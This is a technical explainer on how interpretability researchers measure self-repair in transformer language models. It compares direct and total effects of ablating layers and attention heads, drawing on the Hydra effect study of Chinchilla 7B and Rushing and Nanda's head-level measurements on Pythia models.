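# Measuring self-repair in neural networks from direct and total effects

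## Direct effects, total effects and two ways to measure repair

Self-repair occurs when someone switches off one part of a neural network and later parts change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. It matters most in interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network do. Researchers usually test whether a part is important by removing it, which they call ablation, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Self-repair undermines this test because an important part can look useless if the rest of the network compensates for its absence.

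Nearly all the measurements were made on transformers, the design behind today's language models. The first reports came from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on a narrow task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. When researchers removed the parts that supplied the name, other parts began to supply it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for much smaller parts of several models on ordinary text. Both papers compare what a part contributes directly to the output with what the model loses when that part is removed. For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the loss was smaller than the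 direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

### From components to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Inside a transformer, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

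Two kinds of layer do the adding. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and whose outputs also simply add. MLP layers work on one position at a time, and their output is a sum over individual neurons. So one can cut the total as coarsely or as finely as one likes. A component is any part that adds its output to the running sum, whether a layer, a head or a single neuron. If $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last position, the final residual stream is

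$$r = \sum_i c_i$$

(the original token vector counts as one of the components).

Two more steps turn $r$ into scores. A normalization layer divides the vector by a single number, the normalization scale $\sigma$. In LayerNorm this is the standard deviation of the vector's entries; in RMSNorm, a simpler variant found in Chinchilla and Llama models, it is their root mean square. Then the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, converts the result into one score per token, the logit. Leaving out constants and folding the learned weights of the normalization into $w_t$,

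$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

Everything that follows relies on the right-hand side, where the logit is a sum with one term per component. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, normalization is a linear operation plus a constant only if $\sigma$ stays constant. But $\sigma$ depends on $r$, and therefore on every component, so changing one component slightly rescales all the terms.

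Raw logits also contain a constant that doesn't affect the prediction. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the same result when every logit rises by the same amount, so a component that adds 2 to every logit raises the right answer's logit by 2 without changing the prediction. Both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda remove this constant by centring the logits, which means subtracting their average over the vocabulary. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, considers subtracting either that average or the average over the possible answers. The constant cancels when the score is a difference between logits, as in the true-minus-false margin that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

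The choice of token also matters. McGrath and colleagues track the token that the intact model rates highest, while Rushing and Nanda track the token that actually comes next in the text. When these differ, a component can raise one token's score and lower the other's, so whether it counts as helpful depends on which token is scored.

### What takes the component's place

Removing a component means replacing its output, because later layers still need some value in its place. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt. Researchers usually repeat this with several prompts and average the results; McGrath and colleagues used 15.

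Mean ablation and resample ablation differ in where the averaging happens. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once on the resulting vector, which may not correspond to any real input. Resample ablation runs the model on real activations each time and averages the effects. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled choice for that reason, although the effects vary a lot from one replacement to the next. Zero ablation is the easiest to carry out, but it tends to push the model's activations furthest from those that occurred in training.

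The choice of replacement also determines what "the component's contribution" means. If a head adds the same vector on every prompt, zero ablation may have a large effect, but mean ablation has none because the head's mean output is that same vector.

### The direct effect and the total effect

Let $s$ be the chosen score, say the centred logit of the correct next token, and consider three versions of the same forward pass. In the clean run nobody interferes, and the score is $s_{\text{clean}}$. In the frozen run the experimenter ablates one component and holds every later component at the output it had in the clean run, which gives $s_{\text{frozen}}$. In the free run the experimenter ablates the same component in the same way and lets later components respond, which gives $s_{\text{free}}$. Then

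$$D = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{frozen}}, \qquad T = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{free}}.$$

$D$ is the direct effect and $T$ is the total effect. Both are drops in the score, so both are positive for a component whose removal lowers the score. Only components at the position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect, because anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through a later attention head to reach the prediction.

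$T$ always takes a real ablation. For $D$ there is a shortcut. With $\sigma$ fixed at its clean value the score is a plain sum, and freezing the later components leaves all but one of its terms alone. If $\tilde c$ is the replacement for the component's output $c$,

$$D = \frac{w \cdot c - w \cdot \tilde c}{\sigma}.$$

Computing the direct effect doesn't require a frozen run. One clean pass gives $c$ for every component, and taking its dot product with the unembedding direction gives the component's direct contribution to the logit. This method, called direct logit attribution, remains standard. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it with the scale fixed in this way. Many papers drop the second term and report only $w \cdot c / \sigma$. This is exact under zero ablation, and it is usually close under resample ablation because an output taken from an unrelated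 prompt seldom adds much to the logit of the token in question.

The longer method is to carry out the frozen run. If the experimenter freezes $\sigma$ along with everything else, this gives the same answer as the shorter method, which McGrath and colleagues show by writing out the sum and cancelling terms. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that the two methods gave qualitatively the same results for a set of neurons and differed only in magnitude. Ablating ten of the neurons together also gave the same result as adding up their separate direct effects, as expected if the contributions are additive.

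But measures of repair depend on the magnitude of an effect, and the scale can change that magnitude a great deal. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed the effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences, once with the scale fixed and once by subtracting the head's output and normalizing again. The two figures differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). They differed by exactly zero in a version of the model that the team had fine-tuned with fixed linear layers in place of the normalization layers, so the change in scale accounts for the whole discrepancy.

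Because the difference is that large, a definition of "direct effect" must say whether $\sigma$ can change during the frozen run. If it can, its influence counts as part of $D$; otherwise, that influence falls in the gap between $D$ and $T$ and counts as repair. Rushing and Nanda measure all direct effects using the original scale, and $D$ has that meaning from here on unless an experiment departs from it.

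### The repair difference and the repair fraction

The repair difference is

$$R = D - T,$$

in the same units as the score. The repair fraction is $R/D$, which equals $1 - T/D$.

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. If the clean score is 6.0, the frozen run gives 5.5 and the free run 5.8, so $D = 0.5$ and $T = 0.2$. Later parts of the model restored the difference, $R = 0.3$, which makes the repair fraction $R/D = 0.6$.

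The repair difference, $D - T$, and the repair fraction, $(D - T)/D$, measure different things. A head with a direct effect of $D = 4$ and a total effect of $T = 3.7$ has a repair difference of 0.3, but its repair fraction is under 8%, so the model has compensated for little of the effect of losing the head. The fraction is better for comparing components of different sizes, but it is much less stable because it divides by $D$, and most components have a direct effect close to zero on most tokens.

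$T$ alone cannot measure repair, because a total effect near zero may mean either that the model repaired a large loss or that there was little loss to repair. Components can also rank differently by $D$ than by $T$. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* found that total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat" among 45 components with large direct effects on Chinchilla's multiple-choice answers. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

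With the scale fixed, $R$ has a concrete meaning. Subtract one sum from the other and what remains is the change in every later component's own contribution to the score:

$$R = \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \left( \frac{w \cdot c_j^{\text{free}}}{\sigma} - \frac{w \cdot c_j^{\text{clean}}}{\sigma} \right).$$

In a real model the scale also changes, and Rushing and Nanda assign whatever this sum does not explain to the final normalization. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly warns that the summed attributions of attention heads need not match the effect of intervening on those heads.

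A later component's contribution can increase for two reasons, and $R$ does not distinguish between them. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is $x$ plus a response to $x$, where $x$ normally equals some input $u$. In one version, the response is normally zero and becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed. In the other, the response is always $-x$, so it cancels $x$ in the intact model and becomes zero when $x$ is removed. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both versions. Both have $D = u$, $T = 0$ and a repair fraction of 1, but only the first contains anything like a backup.

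### Repair as an indirect effect

Statisticians used direct and total effects long before anyone applied them to transformers. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of work in epidemiology, gives the example of working out how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attack risk goes through lower blood pressure and how much goes by other routes. The part that goes through an intermediate variable, here blood pressure, is the indirect effect. In a transformer, the later components are the intermediate variables.

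Start from the three runs and subtract:

$$T - D = s_{\text{frozen}} - s_{\text{free}}.$$

The right-hand side, $I$, is the further drop when the later components unfreeze after the component has been removed. Then $T = D + I$ and $R = -I$, so the repair difference is an indirect effect with its sign reversed. For the head above, $I = -0.3$, which means that unfreezing the later components recovers 0.3 logits. With this definition of the indirect effect, $D$ and $I$ always add up to $T$ because $s_{\text{frozen}}$ cancels. Robins and Greenland, who set out the scheme in 1992, called $D$ the pure direct effect and $I$ the total indirect effect.

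Many papers define the indirect effect another way. They leave the component intact and set the later components to the values they would take if it were ablated. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this the natural indirect effect, and the definition in McGrath and colleagues follows the same pattern. The direct effect and the natural indirect effect do not always sum to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug without aspirin, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, giving it without the drug also changes nothing, so the natural indirect effect is zero too. Yet a patient who gets the drug also takes aspirin and recovers, so the total effect is not zero.

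Pearl proves that the simple sum does hold in linear models, which is why fixing the scale helps. Once every component's output is given, the only nonlinear step left before the logit is the division by $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ fixed, the output is a plain sum, both definitions of the indirect effect agree, and $-R$ equals either. If $\sigma$ changes, the two definitions differ, and repair is exactly minus the indirect effect only for $I$ as defined above.

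How much the two measures differ in practice depends on the model and the score. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which changed words in the prompt and treated attention heads as the intermediate variables, found that direct and natural indirect effects added up approximately for the top heads in GPT-2 small. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided relying on an approximation by switching to the total indirect effect and measuring everything in log odds, where the parts sum exactly.

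### Reading the signs

For a helpful component, $D$ is positive, and comparing $T$ with $D$ shows whether later components repaired the damage. If $T$ equals $D$, later components had no net effect and there is no repair. If $T$ is between zero and $D$, repair is partial, and if $T$ is zero, repair is full. If $T$ is negative, removing the component raised the score; this is over-repair, and the fraction exceeds 1. If $T$ is larger than $D$, later components made the loss worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage and do not count as repair. This often happens because later components needed the missing output as an input.

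Some components have a negative direct effect. They lower the score, so removing them should raise it. The map for these components mirrors the one for components with a positive direct effect. Here are both halves, for direct effects of +0.5 and −0.5 logits.

| Case | $T$ if $D = 0.5$ | $R$ | $T$ if $D = -0.5$ | $R$ | $R/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial repair | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
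| Full repair | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Over-repair, or its mirror image | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Downstream breakage, or its mirror image | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

For a harmful component, repair means that later parts take back some of the improvement, and $R$ is negative. The word "repair" does not describe the bottom row, where $D = -0.5$ and $T = -0.7$, because removing the component improves the model by more than the direct effect alone would. A positive $R$ therefore indicates compensation only if $D$ is positive. The fraction has the same meaning in both halves of the table, but averaging $R$ over a mixture of helpful and harmful components makes repair of one sort cancel repair of the other.

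Papers use different sign conventions. Rushing and Nanda subtract the clean score from the ablated one, so the head in the example has a change in direct effect of −0.5 and a change in logit of −0.2. They define self-repair as the change in logit minus the change in direct effect, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This equals the earlier $R$ because both the signs and the order of subtraction are reversed. *The Hydra Effect* is harder to follow because it mixes conventions. Its unembedding measure is positive for a helpful layer, but its ablation measure and its formal definitions of direct and total effect are ablated minus clean, so they are negative for the same layer. The paper also states that the unembedding measure equals the direct effect under zero ablation, although its own derivation makes one the negative of the other.

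Ahmad and colleagues use clean minus ablated, which agrees with $D$ and $T$ as defined here, but their $R$ is the change in one later unit's contribution after a disturbance upstream, where that contribution is itself a total effect. From here on, $D$ and $T$ are always drops in the score and $R$ is always $D - T$, even where the original paper defines them differently.

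## Regression slopes for layer ablations in Chinchilla 7B

In July 2023 McGrath and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of self-repair, on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. The team that first saw the effect in GPT-2 small had suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which encourages the network to learn substitutes. But DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without any form of dropout and it still showed self-repair, so the effect doesn't depend on dropout, though dropout may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor learning to compensate for the damage.

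### The prompts and the ablations

The prompts come from Counterfact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced to test methods for editing the facts a model has learned. Each record has a subject, a relation, the true answer and a false alternative. McGrath and colleagues used only the subject and the relation, which gives prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", whose answer is "baseball".

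They used 1,209 prompts and describe them as the whole dataset. The full version has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), so they must have used a subset. It probably consists of facts the model can recall, since they say that Chinchilla 7B can complete the prompts correctly. The results therefore may not carry over to text where the model doesn't have the right answer available.

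For each prompt, the team ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, and measured the effect on the logit of the model's top token. The ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero when averaged over replacement activations from 15 other prompts.

They replaced the layer's output only at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Based on experiments with GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues argue that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall a fact at the last token of the subject's name, and that later attention layers copy it to the end of the prompt. If Chinchilla handles factual prompts the same way, ablating one attention layer at the final position leaves the fact intact at the subject's position, and a later attention layer can still copy it to the end.

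### A total effect smaller than the direct effect

For most prompts and layers, the total effect $T$ was smaller than the direct effect $D$. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes an input to later layers. The two effects were also poorly correlated everywhere except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects but direct effects close to zero.

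McGrath and colleagues state this result as an inequality in which the unembedding measure is greater than the ablation measure. They give the two measures opposite signs, so the inequality as written would hold for any helpful layer whose removal lowers the score, with or without repair. Their argument makes sense only if both measures are drops in the score, which makes the inequality $D > T$.

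To explain the missing loss, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's contribution before and after an ablation. On one prompt, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the answer token's logit, which they call erasure, and after the ablation these layers lowered it less.

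### The compensatory effect

Both kinds of response raise the score relative to the frozen run, so McGrath and colleagues add them together. Suppose the experimenter ablates attention layer $k$. Let $\Delta a_l$ be the change in the direct contribution of attention layer $l$, ablated run minus clean run, and let $\Delta m_l$ be the same for MLP layer $l$. The compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l > k} \Delta a_l + \sum_{l \ge k} \Delta m_l.$$

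The MLP sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in each layer comes after the attention. When the experimenter ablates an MLP layer instead, both sums start at $k+1$.

This is the sum over later components that gives the repair difference $R = D - T$ when the normalization scale stays fixed. In the real model, ablating a layer changes the scale from $\sigma$ to some new value $\sigma'$. If CE uses the clean scale throughout, the exact relation is

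$$R = \text{CE} + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\left(s_{\text{clean}} - D + \text{CE}\right).$$

The last bracket is the score the ablated model would have at the old scale. The real model divides by $\sigma'$, which rescales that entire score, including the contributions of layers before the ablation. Because the score is usually much larger than the direct effect of one component, a small change in scale can matter. For example, with a clean score of 6.0, a direct effect of 0.5, a compensatory effect of 0.2 and $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02, normalization adds another 0.11 logits. $R$ is then about 0.31, so CE leaves out more than a third of the repair.

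McGrath and colleagues say only that they fix the scale to "the value attained in the forward pass", so it is unclear whether the ablated run uses the clean run's scale or its own. If it uses its own scale, CE includes the rescaling of later layers but still leaves out the rescaling of earlier ones. They don't report how large the omitted part is in Chinchilla.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did report it for GPT-2 XL, on prompts that require the model to retrieve a name. When they zeroed ten attention heads that help retrieve the name, the repair difference was 0.97 logits. Changes in the other components accounted for 0.83 logits of this, and normalization for the remaining 0.14. The normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it became slightly negative once they removed more than about 140 heads. In that model, at least, a measure like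 CE would have measured most of the repair.

CE is more trustworthy as a sum than as a way of assigning credit to particular layers. If layer 20 adds more to the logit after an ablation, a layer between it and the ablated one may have changed its input. Ahmad and colleagues similarly criticize all measurements based on direct contributions to the logits. They argue that these measurements become less reliable further from the output, and they think this is why every compensating component found so far has been in a late layer.

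Summing over all later layers also lets their responses offset one another, which is appropriate for measuring how much of the loss remains. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, instead define a "Hydra score" as the average change in one later layer's influence when an earlier layer is zeroed, and report the largest value over all pairs of layers. This maximum can be positive even if the later layers as a group make the loss worse.

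### Slope and variance explained

With a direct effect and a compensatory effect for each of the 1,209 prompts, McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate regression line for each attention layer:

$$\text{CE} \approx a + bD.$$

Here $D$ is the layer's positive contribution in the clean run. The paper formally defines the direct effect as ablated minus clean, which would make the slope negative under repair. The slope $b$ is how many extra logits later layers restore for each extra logit of direct effect. The intercept $a$ is the predicted response on a prompt where the layer has no direct effect.

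The fit was best at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect. It was poor in early layers, which have little direct effect to repair, and in the last few layers, which have few layers after them to respond. The slope was below one at every layer past 13. McGrath and colleagues conclude that later layers restore about 70% of the lost logits when the ablated layer is in the middle of the network, where the effects are strongest.

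The 92% measures how closely the points follow a line, not the share of the damage that the layers after layer 23 repaired. If later layers repaired exactly a tenth of the damage on every prompt, the direct effect would explain 100% of the variance in the compensatory effect. For an ordinary regression, variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 92% means a correlation of about 0.96. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the compensatory effects and divided by the standard deviation of the direct effects.

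Here are three invented layers, each with the same direct effects on four prompts.

| | Layer X | Layer Y | Layer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE when $D = 1$ | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| CE when $D = 2$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| CE when $D = 3$ | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| CE when $D = 4$ | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Slope $b$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Intercept $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| Total CE / total $D$ | 10% | 70% | 90% |

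Layer X has a perfect fit and almost no repair, while layer Y has a lot of repair but a poor fit because the response varies widely from prompt to prompt. The 92% shows that the response was consistently larger on prompts where layer 23 contributed more, but how large it was depends on the slope. McGrath and colleagues plot the slope at each layer, but the only repaired share they quote is the 70% for the middle layers.

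They also don't explain how they got 70%. It most likely means that the slope was about 0.7. If the line goes through the origin and the scale doesn't change, $T$ would be about $0.3D$, so an ablation would still hurt, but much less than the layer's direct effect suggests.

Layer Z shows why the condition about the origin matters. Its slope is 0.5, but later layers restore more than half the loss on all four prompts. Dividing the equation of the line by $D$ gives a repair fraction of $b + a/D$, which is 150% on the first prompt, 100% on the second and 75% on the last. An intercept like this would mean that part of the response does not depend on the direct effect. For example, later layers might react to the unfamiliar activations from another prompt in a way that happens to favour the top token. Someone who looked only at the slope would miss this part of the response. They might also conclude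 that repair is incomplete, as McGrath and colleagues do from slopes below one, although for layer Z it is complete on the second prompt and more than complete on the first.

McGrath and colleagues do not say whether their fit had an intercept. It probably did, because most statistical software includes one by default, but they report no value for it. If they forced the line through the origin, layer Z's slope would be 0.83 instead of 0.5. Its variance explained would be 47% if measured against the average response, as in an ordinary regression, or 97% if measured against zero, as many packages do when there is no intercept.

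There is some evidence that intercepts matter in practice. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses of individual later units while varying how much of an earlier signal they removed. They needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a shared intercept, the lines for the Mistral model predicted new measurements worse than a constant average would have. This was a different kind of regression, since it varied the size of the intervention and McGrath and colleagues compared prompts under full ablation. It gives no estimate of the intercept in Chinchilla, but it is a reason not to assume that the intercept was zero. (A slope also gives more weight to prompts with unusually large or small direct effects, so it can differ from the average repair fraction even without an intercept.)

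The 70% should not be taken as a general figure for language models either. Gupta and colleagues removed name-retrieving heads from six Pythia models, which share the same training data. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest model (410 million parameters) recovered about 0.55 logits and the largest (12 billion) about 0.12. In a separate test, the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to Chinchilla 7B, lost 0.83 logits of direct contribution and recovered about a third of it. Gupta and colleagues zeroed selected heads at every position and used a different task, so we can't tell which of these differences lowered the figure. Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that all late attention heads are "self-repaired by 70%", because the amount varied too much from head to head.

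### Erasure and self-repair with the same total effect

A regression line shows the size of a response but gives little indication of what produced it. The toy models of erasure and self-repair that McGrath and colleagues wrote down both have the form

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and $f$ is the later response. For erasure, $f = -x$. For self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero gives the following outputs:

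| Model | Clean run | Frozen run | Free run | $D$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $u - u = 0$ | $0 - u = -u$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $u$ | 0 |
| Self-repair | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 + u = u$ | $u$ | 0 |

$T$ is zero in both models because the clean run and the free run have the same output. In the erasure model that output is zero, and the frozen run differs from the clean run only because the experimenter has removed $x$ but kept the cancellation. In the self-repair model the clean run's output does depend on $x$, but something replaces $x$ when it is removed.

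Erasure and self-repair differ in what the later part contributes in the clean run. Under erasure, this contribution is negative and moves towards zero after the ablation, while under self-repair it starts at zero and grows. The Chinchilla results include responses that look like each, and the balance changes with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in attention made up considerably more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the entire response came from MLP layers that erased less. At one point they attribute the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but their own breakdown shows hardly any of that effect at this layer.

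Erasure could also produce a slope near 0.7 without any backup. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that subtracts $0.7x$, for a net gain of $0.3x$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the direct effect is $x$, the total effect is $0.3x$ and the repair difference is $0.7x$. If this happened on every prompt, the regression would have a slope of 0.7 and explain all of the variance, even though no other component had replaced the first one's contribution.

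Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found cancellation in unablated models by comparing the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of the earlier layer's output, the correction changed roughly in proportion, as in the erasure model. But this is probably not the same erasure that McGrath and colleagues found. It was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while the Chinchilla erasure was in late MLPs, and it was missing from GPT-2, where researchers first saw self-repair.

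The increased contribution of attention layer 20 is the best evidence in the Chinchilla study for a real backup. But an attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so it can also rise when a head that was suppressing the answer suppresses it less. Gupta and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 XL, where it accounted for 0.32 of the 0.97 logits of repair. McGrath and colleagues ablated and measured only whole layers, so they could not tell whether a suppressing head had weakened or another head had begun to supply the answer.

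## Logit differences for single attention heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations might give cleaner results. The results were still messy, but other researchers adopted their way of measuring repair, and Gupta and colleagues were still using it in November 2026.

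### The formula and its shortcut

Rushing and Nanda's formula is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where both changes are ablated minus clean. The first is therefore $-T$ and the second is $-D$, so

$$\text{self-repair} = -T - (-D) = D - T = R.$$

$D$ is exactly $\text{DE} - \text{DE}'$, where DE is the contribution of the head's original output to the correct token's logit and DE′ is the contribution of the replacement output. DE′ is usually small when the replacement comes from unrelated text, so Rushing and Nanda often use DE in place of $D$.

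This shortcut gives a repair of $\text{DE} - T$, which is too high by DE′. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its replacement adds 0.2. The true direct effect of the ablation, $D$, is then 0.3. If later components do nothing, $T$ is also 0.3, but the shortcut gives 0.2 logits of repair. If the replacement instead lowers the logit by 0.2 and later components still do nothing, $D$ and $T$ are both 0.7, and the shortcut gives −0.2, as though later components had lowered the logit further.

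A replacement is likely to support the correct token if the head promotes the same common words everywhere, or if all the prompts come from one narrow task. Resample and mean ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. On true-or-false questions, for example, Ahmad and colleagues note that an activation from another question with the same answer changes almost nothing. An activation from a question with the opposite answer pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls "spoofing" to distinguish it from deleting information. Neither replacement has a DE′ near zero. Gupta and colleagues don't have this problem because they set the heads' outputs to zero.

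*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used the shortcut to track one name-supplying head in GPT-2 small while fine-tuning the model on the name task. Repair grew roughly linearly and then shifted abruptly, which the paper interprets as the model becoming more capable of self-repair. But a repair difference can also grow because the head's direct effect grows. If fine-tuning doubles that effect and later components still restore half of it, the repair difference doubles while the repair fraction stays the same.

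### One million tokens of The Pile

Rushing and Nanda made their main measurement on Pythia-1B, using 1 million tokens of The Pile, the large mixed collection of text that the Pythia models were trained on. They used the same number of tokens for the other Pythia models and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for other models such as Llama-7B. At each token, they recorded every head's direct effect and the logit of the correct next token. They then resample ablated the heads one at a time and recorded the correct token's logit again.

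Each head is one point on a plot, with its direct effect $D$ on the horizontal axis and the change in logit, $-T$, on the vertical axis, both averaged over all tokens. Without repair, the change in logit is $-D$, so the head lies on the line $y = -x$. With full repair, the logit doesn't change, so the head lies on the horizontal axis. With partial repair, the head lies between the two lines, and its height above $y = -x$ is the repair difference. For example, a head with $D = 0.5$ and $T = 0.2$ is at (0.5, −0.2), which is 0.3 above $y = -x$.

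For heads with a positive direct effect, points above the horizontal axis represent over-repair and points below the line represent downstream breakage. A head that matters mainly because later components use its output has little direct effect, so it lies close to the vertical axis. The plot can't show whether anything repairs this indirect contribution. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation.

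Many of Pythia-1B's heads lie between the line and the horizontal axis, including some in the last layer. The last-layer heads are surprising because Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no attention head or MLP comes after them. Any apparent repair there must come from the final normalization or from error in the shortcut. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

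They also seem to have replaced each head's output at every position at once, whereas McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output only at the final position. If later heads use the ablated head's output at earlier positions, $T$ includes losses that $D$ does not, which makes repair look smaller than it would with an ablation at one position.

### The top 2% of tokens

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where the head did very little. When comparing repair across models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect (20,000 out of a million), to measure repair of what the head does in the model rather than noise.

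Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit on 2% of tokens and 0.01 on the rest. On the 2%, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.5, because later components restore the other half. On the rest, removing it happens to raise the logit by 0.02.

| Tokens | Average $D$ | Average $T$ | Average $R$ | $R/D$ from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other 98% | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 300% |
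| All tokens | 0.030 | −0.010 | 0.039 | 132% |

The average over all tokens indicates over-repair, even though later components restored only half the loss where the head made a real difference.

With the filter, Rushing and Nanda found repair in many later-layer heads across all the model families, though the amount varied a lot between heads. These averages cover only tokens on which a particular head strongly supported the word that actually came next, so they leave out tokens where the head favoured a wrong word and the many where it helped only a little. Each head also has its own top 2% of tokens, so the averages for two heads come from different text. The filter works by rank, so even a head that never contributes much has a top 2%, where its direct effects may be only a few hundredths of a logit.

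The selected tokens are probably also easier to predict than average. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when one head strongly predicts the correct token, other components probably do too. If so, the model may have more alternatives to that head than it would on a typical token, and the filtered averages may overstate self-repair in general.

### Scatter between individual tokens

Rushing and Nanda also plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these, head 11 in layer 22 (L22H11) and head 6 in layer 20 (L20H6), appear repaired on average, but on some tokens later components restored far less than the head's direct effect, and on others far more.

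The other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, show no clear correlation between direct effect and change in logit. That is unsurprising for a head with little direct effect, but L20H14 has significant direct effects on some tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair such heads almost fully. This is plausible, but the missing correlation shows only that $T$ doesn't grow with $D$. That would be true whether $T$ were about 0 on every token or about 0.4 on every token, and in the second case removing the head would still do damage. A regression of repair on direct effect, like the one for Chinchilla, would have the same slope in both cases, because $D - T$ rises one for one with $D$, and would differ only in its intercept.

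L23H1 is in the last of Pythia-410M's 24 layers, which are numbered from 0, so no later head or MLP could have caused its scatter. The remaining sources are the change in normalization scale and DE′, the replacement's own contribution to the correct token. DE′ affects all four plots, because the horizontal axis shows the original direct effect and any DE′ moves a point up or down. Averaging over many replacements for the same token would reduce this variation, but Rushing and Nanda describe using only one per token and don't report how much of the scatter it explains. Ahmad and colleagues, who think self-repair is more regular than it looks, attribute some of the apparent noise to differences in how much signal each replacement removes.

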